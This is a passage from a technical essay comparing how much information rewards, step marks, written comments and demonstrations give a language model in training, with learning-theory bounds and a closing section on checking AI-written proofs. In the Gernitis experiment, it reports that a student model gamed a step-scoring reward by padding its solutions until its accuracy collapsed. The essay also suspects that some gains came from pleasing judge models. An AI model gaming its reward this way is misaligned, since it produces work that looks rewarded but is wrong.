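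Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who writes about AI, made the comparison for a one-token answer. If the model gives the right token probability $p$, seeing that token provides $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, while a reward for guessing provides at most $H(p)$. These are the two formulas above with $\alpha = p$. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gets 16.6 bits from seeing the token and at most 0.00018 from the reward. Patel added that each tenfold improvement in the success rate takes about the same amount of computation, so a model that starts from scratch spends most of its training at success rates so low that rewards provide almost no information.

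In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that each token still provides about 3 bits late in pretraining. A reasoning model that writes 10,000 tokens before it receives a pass-or-fail reward gets at most 0.0001 bits per token, and a task that takes a million tokens provides at most 0.000001 bits per token. Ord cautions that these figures are upper limits and that a model may learn much less in either kind of training. He also notes that much of the information in pretraining is of little use, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board.

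Ahmad Beirami, who worked on the best-of-$n$ results described earlier, objected to comparing one bit with thousands of tokens. If a student succeeds with probability $\alpha$, a successful example carries $\log_2(1/\alpha)$ bits, however long it is. This is the right measure of the information an example gives about which outputs are acceptable, while Thinking Machines Lab was counting something closer to the surprisal of the whole text. By Beirami's measure, a demonstration carries about seven times as much information as a verdict for a student that succeeds one time in ten. Length still matters for Ord's question, since a longer attempt takes more compute to produce, but it lowers the bits per token of a demonstration in the same proportion as those of a verdict.

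Rishabh Agarwal argued that a reward confirming a one-in-a-million success should change the model's weights more than a reward confirming a one-in-ten success. The surprisals are 19.9 and 3.3 bits, a large difference that an average per episode hides. Common training methods barely reflect this difference. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) has the model attempt each problem several times and weights each attempt by its reward minus the group's average. A success gets a weight of nearly 1 when almost every other attempt fails, and 0.9 when one in ten succeeds. Some versions also divide by the group's standard deviation, which raises the weight of a lone success among 32 attempts to 5.6, compared with 1 when half of them succeed.

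Susan Zhang noted that the limit of one bit comes from giving a single pass-or-fail reward for the whole output. Reinforcement learning does not require this, and a supervisor that rewards intermediate steps or individual tokens can provide more information as the output gets longer.

Dimitris Papailiopoulos and Aryaman Arora discussed whether the update itself adds information. The reward is one number, but training turns it into a gradient that has one entry for each parameter and depends on every token of the attempt. The data-processing inequality answers this for the simplest version of the method, where the update is the reward multiplied by a vector that depends only on the student's weights and what it wrote. A reward of 0 or 1 then allows only two possible updates for any given attempt, so the update carries at most $H(\alpha)$ bits about which outputs are acceptable, even if it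 changes a trillion parameters.

But the attempt may contain the result of a long computation, such as a lemma the student worked out on scratch paper, and the update can make that result easier for the student to reach next time. This adds usable information without adding any from outside. In Mao and colleagues' experiment, random rewards doubled a model's average accuracy, so an update can help even when the reward carries no information about the answers.

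### Several verdicts on one problem

GRPO sends several verdicts about the same problem, and they overlap. Suppose the problem has a single correct answer, and the student makes $K$ attempts that contain $M$ different answers. The verdicts can then follow only $M + 1$ patterns: "yes" for every attempt that gave one particular answer and "no" for the rest, or "no" throughout. A signal with $M+1$ possible values carries at most

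$$\log_2(M+1) \le \log_2(K+1)$$

bits about anything.

Thirty-two attempts at one problem therefore provide at most 5.04 bits, not 32. For the run with 10,000 problems, this lowers the maximum from 320,000 bits to about 50,000, and the maximum is lower still if the model often repeats an answer. Hard problems provide even less. If 1,000 answers are equally likely and the student tries 32 different ones, the verdicts carry 0.36 bits, because all 32 are probably wrong.

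*Why is LoRA Effective in RL Fine-tuning* (Lu, 2025) summarizes a related bound by Yingru Li, which applies when each attempt receives a single weight that depends on the rewards of the whole batch. One attempt's update then carries at most $\log_2 B$ bits for a batch of $B$ attempts, regardless of the model's size.

Proofs are different because several different attempts can be valid. The verdicts on 32 proofs have $2^{32}$ possible patterns, so they can carry up to 32 bits. They come close to that only if the student succeeds about half the time and its attempts differ enough that knowing the verdict on one barely helps predict the others.

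### Marks on steps and tokens

Supervising the parts of an output works like the digit questions in the 40-digit example, where a verdict on a whole guess gave the student almost no information. If the supervisor marks each digit of one guess right or wrong, the student gets all 40 bits at once, because a digit marked wrong must have the other value.

Most steps of a proof leave more than two options, and a competent student gets most steps right, so the gain is smaller. Suppose a proof has 20 steps and the student gets each one right 95% of the time, independently. A verdict on the whole proof carries 0.94 bits. Pointing to the first mistake provides 3.7 bits, and marking every step provides 5.7. Marking every step would provide the maximum of one bit per step only if the student were wrong half the time.

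If the supervisor misjudges 5% of steps at random, half of the steps it marks as wrong are actually correct, because correct steps are 19 times as common as mistakes. The marks then carry 0.17 bits per step instead of 0.29, and a valid 20-step proof has a 64% chance of getting at least one false mark. Training on these marks would teach the student to avoid some correct steps.

In a student project at Stanford, Gernitis (2026, *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density*) compared three kinds of reward within one training method. The student model, the small Qwen3-1.7B, trained for 100 rounds on MATH, a collection of competition problems, with 16 attempts per round. Before training, it solved 37.5% of 100 test problems. Gernitis did 18 runs for each reward and varied how many parameters training could change.

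| Reward | What it judged | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| One per answer | Whether the final answer was correct | about 52% |
| One per step | Another model's estimate that the step was on a correct path | peak near 48%, then 0% |
| One per token | How much more likely a larger model was to write that token | about 43% |

The reward with the fewest bits did best. The model that scored the steps never saw the correct answers, and each additional step could earn more reward, so the student wrote longer and longer solutions until it reached the length limit before giving an answer. The per-token reward came from Qwen3-8B, which solved 64% of the full test set when Gernitis sampled it before training, compared with 30% for the student. This reward trained the student to write like the larger model, which is only indirectly related to being right. It also pulled the student toward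 the larger model's much longer solutions, which average about 3,200 tokens, compared with a training limit of 1,536.

This was a short test of one small model, and it doesn't rule out large gains from per-token signals. Gernitis cites earlier work by Thinking Machines Lab that reported a speed-up of 50 to 100 times from a larger model's per-token rewards. But a signal that can carry more bits improves the student only if those bits concern whether the output is correct. The number-guessing experiment failed in a similar way. A reward for getting closer to the target should have been more informative than "right" or "wrong", but the network needed about 7,000 attempts for $N = 10$ and did not learn the larger targets within 10,000. The blog post attributes this to the network collecting partial credit for near misses.

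Rewarding parts of an output can also bring modest gains. *Learning to Think* (2025) divides a model's reasoning into successive stretches and rewards each one for how much it improves performance. It reports accuracy gains of about 2 to 3% and an efficiency gain of about 1.3 times.

### Written comments

A comment such as "the third step divides by zero" can identify a mistake, explain it and suggest a correction, and it takes less work to write than a full proof. But comments exist only during training, and users want a good answer on the first try. Three groups tested ways for a student to learn from comments and then work without them.

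| Task | Before training | Trained on rewards only | Trained with comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves puzzles (Song and colleagues) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% and 88.0% |
| Shortest-path puzzles (Song and colleagues) | 3.4% | 38.5% | 83.0% and 90.5% |
| MATH500 problems (Song and colleagues) | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% and 56.7% |

Song and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B using comments written by a much larger model, Qwen3-235B. In their first method, which produced the lower figure in each row, the student reads the comment and writes a second attempt, then learns to give that attempt without the comment. The second method trains the student to predict the comment, so even a failed attempt provides text to learn from. Replacing the comments with "Your previous answer was correct" (or "incorrect") made the first method much less effective, which is good evidence that the content of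 the comments mattered. The gains were large on puzzles and small on mathematics. On a third puzzle, both methods reached about 98%, while ordinary reward training reached 95.0% if the student could read each comment and try again during training. On the two puzzles in the table, reward training with comments and second attempts did no better than training on single attempts.

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use feedback from running the student's code, such as an error message and the input that caused it. They give the feedback to a copy of the student and compute how likely that copy would have been to write each token of the original attempt. The mistake is probably in the tokens the copy would now avoid. In one example, the student writes a function that lists the numbers from 1 to $n$, and the feedback is "Don't include n."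 The copy disagrees with the few tokens that set the end of the range. The feedback doesn't include the location of the error, so the student has to find it.

On 131 recent programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench, this method raised Qwen3-8B's score from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and it matched GRPO's final score with a quarter of the attempts. Hübotter and colleagues also tested separately whether the feedback and locating mistakes helped. The method still beat GRPO when they averaged the signals from all the tokens into one number per attempt, and token-by-token signals improved it further. Fine-tuning on the successful answers that the student wrote after reading the feedback reached 42.7%, slightly above GRPO, although it used twice as many attempts.

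Combining two kinds of feedback worked better than using either alone. The student reached 39.9% when trained with only the computer's output, 42.6% with only a correct solution it had found in another attempt, and 48.3% with both. Also showing the copy the student's failed attempt lowered the result to 44.5%, because the copy then tended to repeat that attempt.

The correct solutions also helped when there was no written feedback. On science questions and tool-use tasks that returned only "right" or "wrong", Hübotter and colleagues used the student's correct solutions to find the mistakes in its failed attempts. Their method averaged 70.2% accuracy, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. Both methods received the same kind of verdict, so the improvement came from using the verdicts better rather than from extra supervision.

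This method only works if the student can interpret the feedback, for example by connecting an error message to a line of its code. Its advantage over GRPO was large for the larger Qwen3 models and slight for the smaller ones, and it did worse than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the earlier Qwen2.5 series.

Comments can also help on tasks that have no correct answer. In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on ten tasks that involve imitating people, such as predicting a character's choices or playing a user in a conversation. A judge model scored each attempt and wrote comments, Qwen3-8B revised the attempt, and training used both versions. The average score rose from 0.533 before training to 0.678 with GRPO and 0.726 with comments. Training with comments did slightly worse than GRPO on two of the ten tasks,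 role-playing literary characters and simulating students' mistakes in mathematics. Where a model also judges the final test, part of the gain may come from learning what such judges score highly.

A comment can be wrong in more ways than a verdict. It can mark a sound step as wrong, give a false reason for a correct objection, or suggest a repair that introduces a new mistake, and a student trained to follow it will learn all of these errors. The experiments give little indication of how often a weak supervisor would make them, because the critic in Song and colleagues' tests had about 30 times as many parameters as the student, and the error messages in Hübotter and colleagues' tests came from running the code.

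## How many examples each kind of supervision needs

The number of bits in an example limits how fast a student can learn, but it doesn't determine how many examples the student needs, because some of those bits may not help with new questions. Learning theory studies the number of examples directly, assuming that one rule from a known collection determines which answers are correct and that the student has unlimited computation. The number needed is the smallest that very probably brings the student's error rate on new questions below a target ε, whichever rule is true and however the questions are distributed. A real student may need more examples because it can't compare every rule, or fewer because its questions are not the worst case.

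The count depends on what the student sees after each question:

- the correct answer, when there is only one
- a verdict on the student's own answer
- a demonstration, which here means one correct answer that the supervisor picks from several
- the full set of correct answers

### The price of verdicts when one answer is correct

Suppose one of 1,000 possible rules gives the correct answer to every question, and each question has ten possible answers, only one of them correct. The student always gives the answer that the largest number of remaining rules support. If the supervisor reveals the correct answer after each mistake, the student can eliminate at least half of the remaining rules, because its wrong answer had at least as much support as the correct one. It therefore makes at most 9 mistakes. If the supervisor only says "wrong", the student can eliminate only the rules that supported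 its own answer. These may be as few as a tenth of the remaining rules, so it makes at most 65 mistakes.

Daniely and Halbertal (2018), in *The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification*, which first appeared in 2013, extended this comparison to every collection of rules, including infinite ones. Questions arrive one at a time, and an opponent may choose them to be as hard as possible. The size of a collection is its Littlestone dimension, the largest number of questions that an opponent can ask in a row so that two different answers to the next one always remain possible. In the worst case, a student that sees the answers makes between half that number of mistakes and that number. With verdicts and $k$ possible answers, it makes at most $4k \ln k$ times the Littlestone dimension. Verdicts therefore multiply the number of mistakes by at most

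$$8\,k \ln k.$$

For ten answers, this upper limit is about 184, far above the sevenfold difference in the example. Daniely and Halbertal also show that the factor can be at least $(k-1)/2$, which is 4.5 for ten answers. This happens when the rules allow every combination of answers, so the answer to one question doesn't help with another and the student must find each by elimination. The factor can therefore grow in proportion to $k$, and the only doubt is whether the upper limit needs its logarithm. The upper limit is loose for small $k$. With two answers it is 11, but the actual factor is 1 because "wrong" reveals the correct answer.

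If no rule is always right, theorists count regret, the number of mistakes a student makes beyond those of the best rule. Daniely and Halbertal prove that the price of verdicts then grows only about as fast as $\sqrt{k}$. Erez, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *The Real Price of Bandit Information in Multiclass Classification*, found that it can be much smaller when each question has one correct answer, or a small fixed number of them. With $N$ rules and $T$ questions, the lowest regret that a student can guarantee from verdicts is, up to logarithmic factors,

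$$\min\left\{N+\sqrt{T},\ \sqrt{kT\log N}\right\}.$$

A student that sees the answers has a regret of about $\sqrt{T}$. Suppose there are a million questions with 10,000 possible answers each, and ignore the logarithms. A student that sees the answers then has a regret of about 1,000. A student that sees only verdicts has a regret of about 2,000 if there are 1,000 rules, and about 100,000 if there are 100 million rules.

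When $N$ is below about $\sqrt{kT}$, which is 100,000 here, verdicts don't increase the part of the regret that grows with the number of questions. Erez and colleagues conclude that verdicts add no regret in this case, but the student still makes a fixed number of mistakes, about $N$, so with 50,000 rules its regret would be about 51,000.

### When the possible answers are all 500-token texts

With $k = 10^{2500}$ possible 500-token texts, an upper limit of $8k \ln k$ is too large to be useful. The lower limit is a bigger problem, because a student that considered every combination of proofs possible would need about $10^{2500}/2$ guesses for each theorem.

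The factor $k$ arises because the student starts with little information, but a pretrained student starts with much more. In the example with 1,000 rules, each "wrong" eliminated at least a tenth of the rules because the most popular of the ten answers had at least a tenth of the votes. A good prior can give a much better guarantee. I infer this from the voting argument, and neither paper proves it for pretrained models.

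Suppose the student gives each rule a weight according to how plausible it seems after pretraining, and the true rule starts with a share $w$ of the total. Suppose also that for every question the student can find an output that is acceptable under at least a share $\alpha$ of the remaining weight. It writes that output. Each "wrong" then eliminates at least a share $\alpha$ of the weight but never the true rule, so the total number of mistakes is at most

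$$\frac{\ln(1/w)}{\alpha}.$$

For $\alpha = 0.001$ and $w$ of one in a million, the limit is about 13,800 mistakes, however many questions there are. The formula doesn't depend on the length of the texts or the number of possible texts. A student that learned nothing from one question to the next would need about 1,000 tries for each, so the shared rule starts to help after about 14 questions. The argument also works when many outputs are acceptable, because marking an output wrong eliminates every rule that would have accepted it.

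The weak point is the assumption that $\alpha$ holds for every question. If the student's best attempt at some theorem has a one-in-a-trillion chance of being correct, that theorem alone can take about a trillion verdicts.

### One verdict against any number of demonstrations

A theorem usually has several valid proofs, but a supervisor who writes one of them doesn't show the student the others. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies how this affects the number of examples the student needs. In the paper's model, each rule assigns every question a set of at most $\ell$ correct answers, and the student succeeds if it gives any of them.

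One of their examples has three possible answers, 1, 2 and 3, to every question. The student knows that one of two situations holds:

- Answer 1 is always correct, and so is exactly one of the answers 2 and 3. Which of these two it is varies from question to question without any pattern.
- Answers 2 and 3 are always correct, and answer 1 never is.

The supervisor always demonstrates answer 2 or answer 3. If answer 1 is always correct, the supervisor shows whichever of the other two is also correct. If answer 1 is never correct, the supervisor may show the same sequence of 2s and 3s. In that case, the demonstrations contain no information about whether answer 1 is correct.

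Suppose there is a two-thirds chance that answer 1 is always correct. Then answer 1 is wrong with probability one third. Answers 2 and 3 are also each wrong with probability one third, because each is wrong half the time if answer 1 is always correct and never wrong otherwise. The student therefore has a one-third chance of being wrong on a new question, whichever answer it gives. With a million questions and 1,000 demonstrations, it is wrong about a third of the time on nearly all of the questions. More demonstrations help only by letting it memorize the answers to particular questions, and the supervisor can always draw questions from a larger pool.

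A single verdict solves the problem. The student tries answer 1 on any question. If it is correct, the student gives answer 1 from then on, and if not, answer 2, and it never makes another mistake. With the two-thirds chance above, this verdict carries 0.92 bits. A thousand demonstrations take 1,000 bits to record, because each is equally likely to be 2 or 3 as far as the student knows, but none of those bits show whether answer 1 is correct.

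The earlier figure of $\log_2(1/\alpha)$ bits per demonstration about the acceptable set assumed that the supervisor chooses among acceptable outputs in proportion to the student's preferences. This supervisor breaks that assumption because it never shows answer 1. If it picked at random between the two correct answers, ten demonstrations would almost settle the matter, since all ten would omit answer 1 only once in 1,024 cases. The example matters in practice to the extent that human experts avoid some kinds of correct answer, perhaps because they find them ugly or would never think of them.

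### How fast the error falls

Even when demonstrations work, learning from them can take many examples. Hanneke and colleagues measure the size of a collection of rules by a dimension $d$, the largest number of questions on which the rules allow every combination of conflicting answer sets. Sets conflict if no single answer belongs to all of them. If every question accepts answer 1 and either 2 or 3, then $d = 0$ and the student needs no examples, because answer 1 is always accepted. For a fixed $\ell$ and a finite list of $k$ possible answers, the following numbers of examples suffice, up to constants and logarithms.

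| What the student sees | Examples that suffice for error rate $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|
| Every correct answer | $d/\varepsilon$ |
| A verdict on one answer | $kd/\varepsilon$ |
| One demonstrated answer | $d'/\varepsilon^{\ell}$, if $d'$ is finite |

The factor $k$ in the verdict row again comes from guessing, because the student tries answers uniformly at random during training. The $d'$ in the last row is the dimension of a larger collection of rules. If a supervisor shows only answers that two rules share, the student can't tell the rules apart and has to give answers that are correct under both. The larger collection therefore adds new rules that accept only the answers shared by a group of original rules. Groups of up to $\ell+1$ rules are enough. If some rules have no answer in common, we can pick one of them and, for each of its at most $\ell$ answers, another rule that rejects it.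 These at most $\ell+1$ rules already have no answer in common. In the three-answer example, $d$ is 1 but $d'$ is infinite.

Reducing the error rate tenfold takes about ten times as many examples with full sets or verdicts, but it can take 1,000 times as many with demonstrations when each question has three correct answers. Hanneke and colleagues prove that some collections are this hard. In the two-answer version of their construction, the questions are the cells of a 100-by-100 grid, and the possible answers are A and B. A coin toss in each cell picks one answer that is certain to be correct. The other answer is also correct, unless it is A in one hidden row or B in one hidden column. The supervisor always demonstrates the answer picked by the coin toss, which gives no clue about the hidden row or column.

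On a cell that the student hasn't seen, any answer has a 1 in 200 chance of being wrong. To reduce its overall error rate to 0.1%, the student must therefore have seen about 80% of the 10,000 cells, which takes about 16,000 random demonstrations. With full sets, a cell with only one correct answer reveals a hidden line, and the student finds both lines after about 300 examples on average. With verdicts, the student can try A until it is told "wrong" and then B until it is told "wrong", which takes about 400 tries. After that, it can make a mistake only where the two lines cross.

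Hanneke and colleagues say they themselves proved the results for full sets and verdicts with a finite answer list, and developed the others, including those on demonstrations, with help from Claude and ChatGPT. The two examples are simple enough to check by hand, but the general rates depend on proofs that run to many pages.

These rates don't transfer easily to proofs or programs. Changes of wording alone can give one proof $2^{100}$ correct versions, and a rate with an exponent that large is uninformative. Treating all rewordings of a proof as a single answer would reduce $\ell$ to the number of essentially different proofs, but a student that trains on text would first have to recognize the rewordings as the same proof. Hanneke and colleagues also prove that, without a limit on the number of correct answers, no dimension of the usual kind can separate learnable collections from unlearnable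 ones.

### Learning what is correct rather than what the supervisor writes

Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, avoid the limit on the number of correct answers by assuming a finite collection of $N$ rules for what counts as correct. An ideal student then needs on the order of $\log_2 N/\varepsilon$ demonstrations, however many texts are possible and however many are correct. This is consistent with the three-answer example, in which every question adds a separate coin toss. With $n$ questions, the example's collection has $2^n + 1$ rules, so $\log_2 N$ is about $n$ and the result guarantees nothing until the student has seen about as many demonstrations as there are questions.

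Every rule starts with a weight of 1, and the student gives the answer accepted by rules with the greatest total weight. After each demonstration, the method eliminates the rules that reject the supervisor's answer and doubles the weight of those that accept it but reject the student's answer. It does this even though nobody has told the student whether its own answer was wrong. Because the student chose the answer with the most weight, doubling never adds more weight than elimination removes, so the total never exceeds its starting value of $N$, the number of rules. Each mistake doubles the weight of the true rule, which can't exceed that total, so the student makes at most $\log_2 N$ mistakes, or 9 with 1,000 rules. Joshi and colleagues also show that a simple majority vote among the remaining rules can make hundreds of mistakes.

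Ordinary fine-tuning on demonstrations instead maximizes likelihood, which means that it makes the supervisor's exact answers as probable as possible. This works well if the supervisor's way of choosing answers belongs to a small known collection, but Joshi and colleagues prove that it can fail completely if only the rule for which answers are correct belongs to such a collection. In their simplest case, the possible answers are 0 and 1, and one rule accepts only 0 while the other accepts both. If the first rule is true, every demonstration shows 0, which is consistent with both rules, and a student that maximizes likelihood may still answer 1 to a question it hasn't seen.

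Having each rule predict that the supervisor picks evenly among its correct answers can fail to fix this. Suppose a question has 200 possible answers. The true rule accepts answers 1 to 101, a false rule accepts answers 101 to 200, and the supervisor always gives answer 101, which is correct. The true rule predicts this answer with probability 1/101 and the false rule with probability 1/100. After 1,000 demonstrations, the likelihood favours the false rule by about 21,000 to 1, and a student that adopts it and picks evenly among its answers will be correct only 1% of the time. More of these correct demonstrations would only increase the likelihood ratio in favour of the false rule.

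These are worst cases, so they don't show that fine-tuning a language model usually fails. The better method is currently impractical because it has to search all possible texts for the one with the most weight. It mainly shows that a student can learn which answers are correct without learning how the supervisor chooses among them.

### Imperfect demonstrations and several attempts

Supervisors also demonstrate wrong answers. In *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, Chakraborty and Ma (2026) ask how many demonstrations a student needs to do nearly as well as an imperfect supervisor, and how that number changes if the student can give several answers to each question and is scored on the best one. Developers often test models this way and call the metric pass@k.

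If the student may give only one answer per question, the number of demonstrations it needs can grow as $1/\varepsilon^2$. If it may give two or more, the number grows only as $1/\varepsilon$, however bad the supervisor is. For example, suppose a question has two possible answers, only one of them correct, and the supervisor gives the correct one 52% of the time. A student that may give only one answer and must come within one percentage point of that accuracy has to detect this small bias, which takes thousands of demonstrations. A student that may give two answers can give both, so it needs no demonstrations.

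Further answers help less. By the theorem's formula, a student that chooses among 1,000 rules and gives two answers needs at most about 4,000 demonstrations to come within one percentage point of its supervisor with 95% confidence. If it gives 32 answers, it needs at most about 1,600. This gain can disappear if the student has to match the supervisor under every rule in the collection at once.

Someone still has to identify the better answer. A user who picks between a and b supplies one bit per question, a signal the student needed thousands of demonstrations to replace. If the supervisor had judged either answer once during training, the student would have known from then on which was correct.

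### When seeing the reasoning helps

So far the student has seen only answers. Many training sets also show the reasoning, or chain of thought, that leads to each answer. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, measure how much this helps. Their example is whether 8.9 or 8.10 is larger, which earlier language models sometimes got wrong. Suppose a student reads the digits after the point as a whole number, and so thinks 8.10 is larger because 10 is more than 9. It will still be right about 3.25 and 3.41 and many other pairs, so correct answers alone expose its mistake only occasionally. Worked solutions that compare the numbers digit by digit could expose it on almost every question.

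CoT information makes this precise. Take all the wrong rules whose final answers differ from the true rule's on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of questions. For each of them, find the probability that it matches the true rule on a random question in both its reasoning and its answer. If $q$ is the highest of these probabilities, the CoT information is $-\ln q$. (When the rules form an infinite collection, $q$ is the smallest number that none of the probabilities exceed.) A wrong rule matches $m$ worked examples in a row with probability at most $q^m$. With $N$ rules, the chance that any seriously wrong rule survives is therefore at most $Nq^m$, and the student can be confident of eliminating them all after

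$$m = \frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\delta)}{-\ln q}$$

examples, where $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of failure.

For 1,000 rules, an error rate of 1% and 95% confidence, a student that sees only answers needs up to 986 examples, because a wrong rule may give the right answer 99% of the time. If every wrong rule differs from the true one somewhere in its reasoning on at least half of the questions, then $q = 0.5$ and 15 examples are enough. If the reasoning always differs, one example is enough.

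The formula doesn't include the length of the reasoning, so a ten-page solution helps the student no more than a bare answer if the wrong rules would have produced the same ten pages. A single wrong rule can also remove most of the gain. If its output matches the true reasoning except in the last line on just over 1% of questions, the student needs about 300 examples to eliminate it, even if 15 are enough for all the others.

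Altabaa and colleagues also prove lower bounds in terms of the same quantity, and their simulations with two families of simple artificial rules agreed closely with the theory. In the theory, each rule has exactly one chain of reasoning per question, but real problems usually have several sound ones. Treating every departure from the supervisor's reasoning as an error would then cause the same trouble as maximizing likelihood.

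### Pointing to the first mistake

Feedback can also respond to the student's own reasoning. Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, study a student that tries something, receives a comment in words and tries again, without ever seeing a score. They measure a task's difficulty by its transfer eluder dimension, which is the length of the longest series of attempts in which each new attempt's score is still uncertain after the comments on all the earlier ones. A score is uncertain when two explanations of the task both fit the comments so far but predict clearly different scores for the new attempt. Useful comments keep this series short, but it never ends if the comments are random text.

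The main example is a hidden solution with $L$ steps, each of which is one of $n$ options. The last column of the table is a calculation for 10 steps with 10 options each, assuming a student that starts with random guesses and never repeats a mistake it knows about.

| Comment on each attempt | Transfer eluder dimension, at most of order | Average failed attempts, 10 steps and 10 options |
|---|---|---|
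| Whether the whole solution is correct | $n^L$ | 5 billion |
| Which step is the first wrong one | $nL$ | 45 |
| The first wrong step, with its correction | $L$ | 9 |
| All the correct steps | constant | 1 |

With either kind of supervision, the student has to find one of 10 billion possible solutions, which takes 33 bits. A verdict on the first attempt carries about 3.5 billionths of a bit, because the answer is almost certain to be "no". The position of the first mistake has 11 possible values, counting "no mistake", so it could carry up to 3.5 bits. On the first attempt it carries about 0.52 bits, because the first step is wrong nine times in ten. That is enough, because the student can then work on one step at a time instead of all ten together.

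The exponential gap, like the factor $k$ for verdicts, depends on how little the student already knows. A student that gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time writes a fully correct solution 36% of the time, so a supervisor who only accepts or rejects whole solutions sees a correct one after about 2.8 attempts on average. Comments on particular steps help far more when the student is weak at several steps at once.

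Xu and colleagues prove that learning from comments is never harder than learning from scores, provided the student can tell which explanations a comment rules out and the comments are not systematically misleading. They also built an algorithm on this principle, in which a language model proposes several explanations and checks them against the feedback. It did better than ordinary step-by-step prompting at Battleship and Minesweeper, a result they describe as preliminary evidence.

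### Are more bits always better?

Extra supervision can never hurt an ideal student, because the student can ignore it. But replacing one kind of supervision with another, even one that carries more bits, is safe only if the student can work out the old signal from the new one. From the full set of correct answers, the student can work out the verdict on any answer and produce a demonstration itself, so full sets are always at least as good as verdicts or demonstrations. When there is only one correct answer, the student can work out every verdict from it, which is why verdicts never did better than answers in the 2013 and 2024 results.

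When a question has several correct answers, a demonstration shows that one of them is correct but may not show whether any other answer is. A verdict on the student's answer can show whether it is correct even if the supervisor would never have written it, but it doesn't provide a correct answer when the student fails. Because neither signal can replace the other, no count of bits can rank them for every task.

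The student's own uncertainty is a better guide to which signal to ask for. If the student can't produce anything acceptable, a demonstration gives it an acceptable example, which thousands of rejections would not. If it has an unusual proof that some of its plausible rules accept and others reject, a correct verdict on that proof could teach it more than another hundred proofs in the supervisor's usual style.

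## What a supervisor must know to judge a proof, plan or program

A verdict on a proof carries at most one bit, however long the proof is. Longer proofs take more work to judge correctly, but a supervisor could send the same bit by tossing a coin, without reading the proof. The number of bits in a verdict therefore does not measure how much the supervisor had to know. The knowledge needed depends on the kind of output. A proof contains everything that determines whether it is valid. A program shows its behaviour only on the inputs that someone tries, and a plan can fail because of facts its text doesn't mention.

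### Proofs that people check

One wrong step, even a wrong sign, can invalidate a whole proof, so a judge has to understand every step. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. It withdrew three of them less than 24 hours later, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* traces the withdrawals to a sign error that invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones.

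Few people can do this kind of reading. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the proofs that no computer has checked, which are more than half of the total. A colleague of Melissa Lee, another mathematician, could not understand the manuscript about one of the colleague's favourite problems.

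Reading only part of a proof doesn't help much in judging whether it is correct. In late October, OpenAI announced that a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework from particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. The proof is 1,147 pages long. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI is withholding it while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, and that they want to be convinced it is correct before releasing it. If the proof contained one error, a judge who read 100 random pages would have about a 9% chance of reading the page with the error.

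Spot checks can work if the proof is in a special form. The PCP (probabilistically checkable proofs) theorem, proved in the early 1990s, shows that anyone with a complete formal proof can rewrite it so that a checker needs to read only a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is. The rewritten proof is longer, but not exponentially so. The checker always accepts the rewritten version of a valid proof. If the claim has no proof of the permitted length, the checker rejects any text at least half the time, because in this format a false claim causes inconsistencies almost everywhere. Twenty independent checks reduce the chance of accepting a false claim to less than one in a million. The checker reads much less of the proof this way, but still has to know exactly what the claim is, in a formal language.

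### Proofs that a computer checks

A computer can usually read the whole proof. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and definitions. The kernel needs no mathematical insight, and who or what wrote the proof makes no difference. According to *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026), a successful check establishes that the proof proves the proposition as Lean has interpreted it, given the definitions and axioms in use. About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's October release have Lean versions.

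The Lean version of the statement about primes is one line, which says that for every number $n$ there is a prime greater than $n$ that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4. The supervisor has to read that line and know how Lean defines "prime" and "remainder", but can ignore the 500 tokens of proof. *Studying proof data with proof theory* notes Kallel and El Louadi's finding that, in another release of AI-written results, the statements a person had to check were a small fraction of the proof.

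Those few lines can still be wrong. *Maestro* (2026) describes an error in a collection of formal test problems. One problem, from the Putnam mathematics competition, asks for a proof that $f(1/2)$ is irrational, where $f$ is a certain infinite sum. The formal version contained `f 1/2`, which Lean interprets as $f(1)/2$. The sum for $f(1)$ diverges, and Lean gives divergent sums the value 0, so the formal statement claimed that 0 is irrational. That is impossible to prove, so a search for a proof could reveal the mistake. A mistake that made the statement easier to prove would be more dangerous, because a proof would pass the check and the supervisor would believe that the harder, intended theorem had been proved.

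A formal proof can also differ from the text that people read. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to a famous open problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argued in a preprint that parts of the written proof, including an estimate involving pressure, did not match the Lean version. According to Hindustan Times, Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution and the paper describes something different. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the Lean check is good evidence that the theorem is true but weak evidence for the argument in the paper, which is the part mathematicians want to learn from.

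A perfect checker doesn't make the student better at finding proofs. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 open problems to settle in Lean, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with 3%.

### Programs and plans

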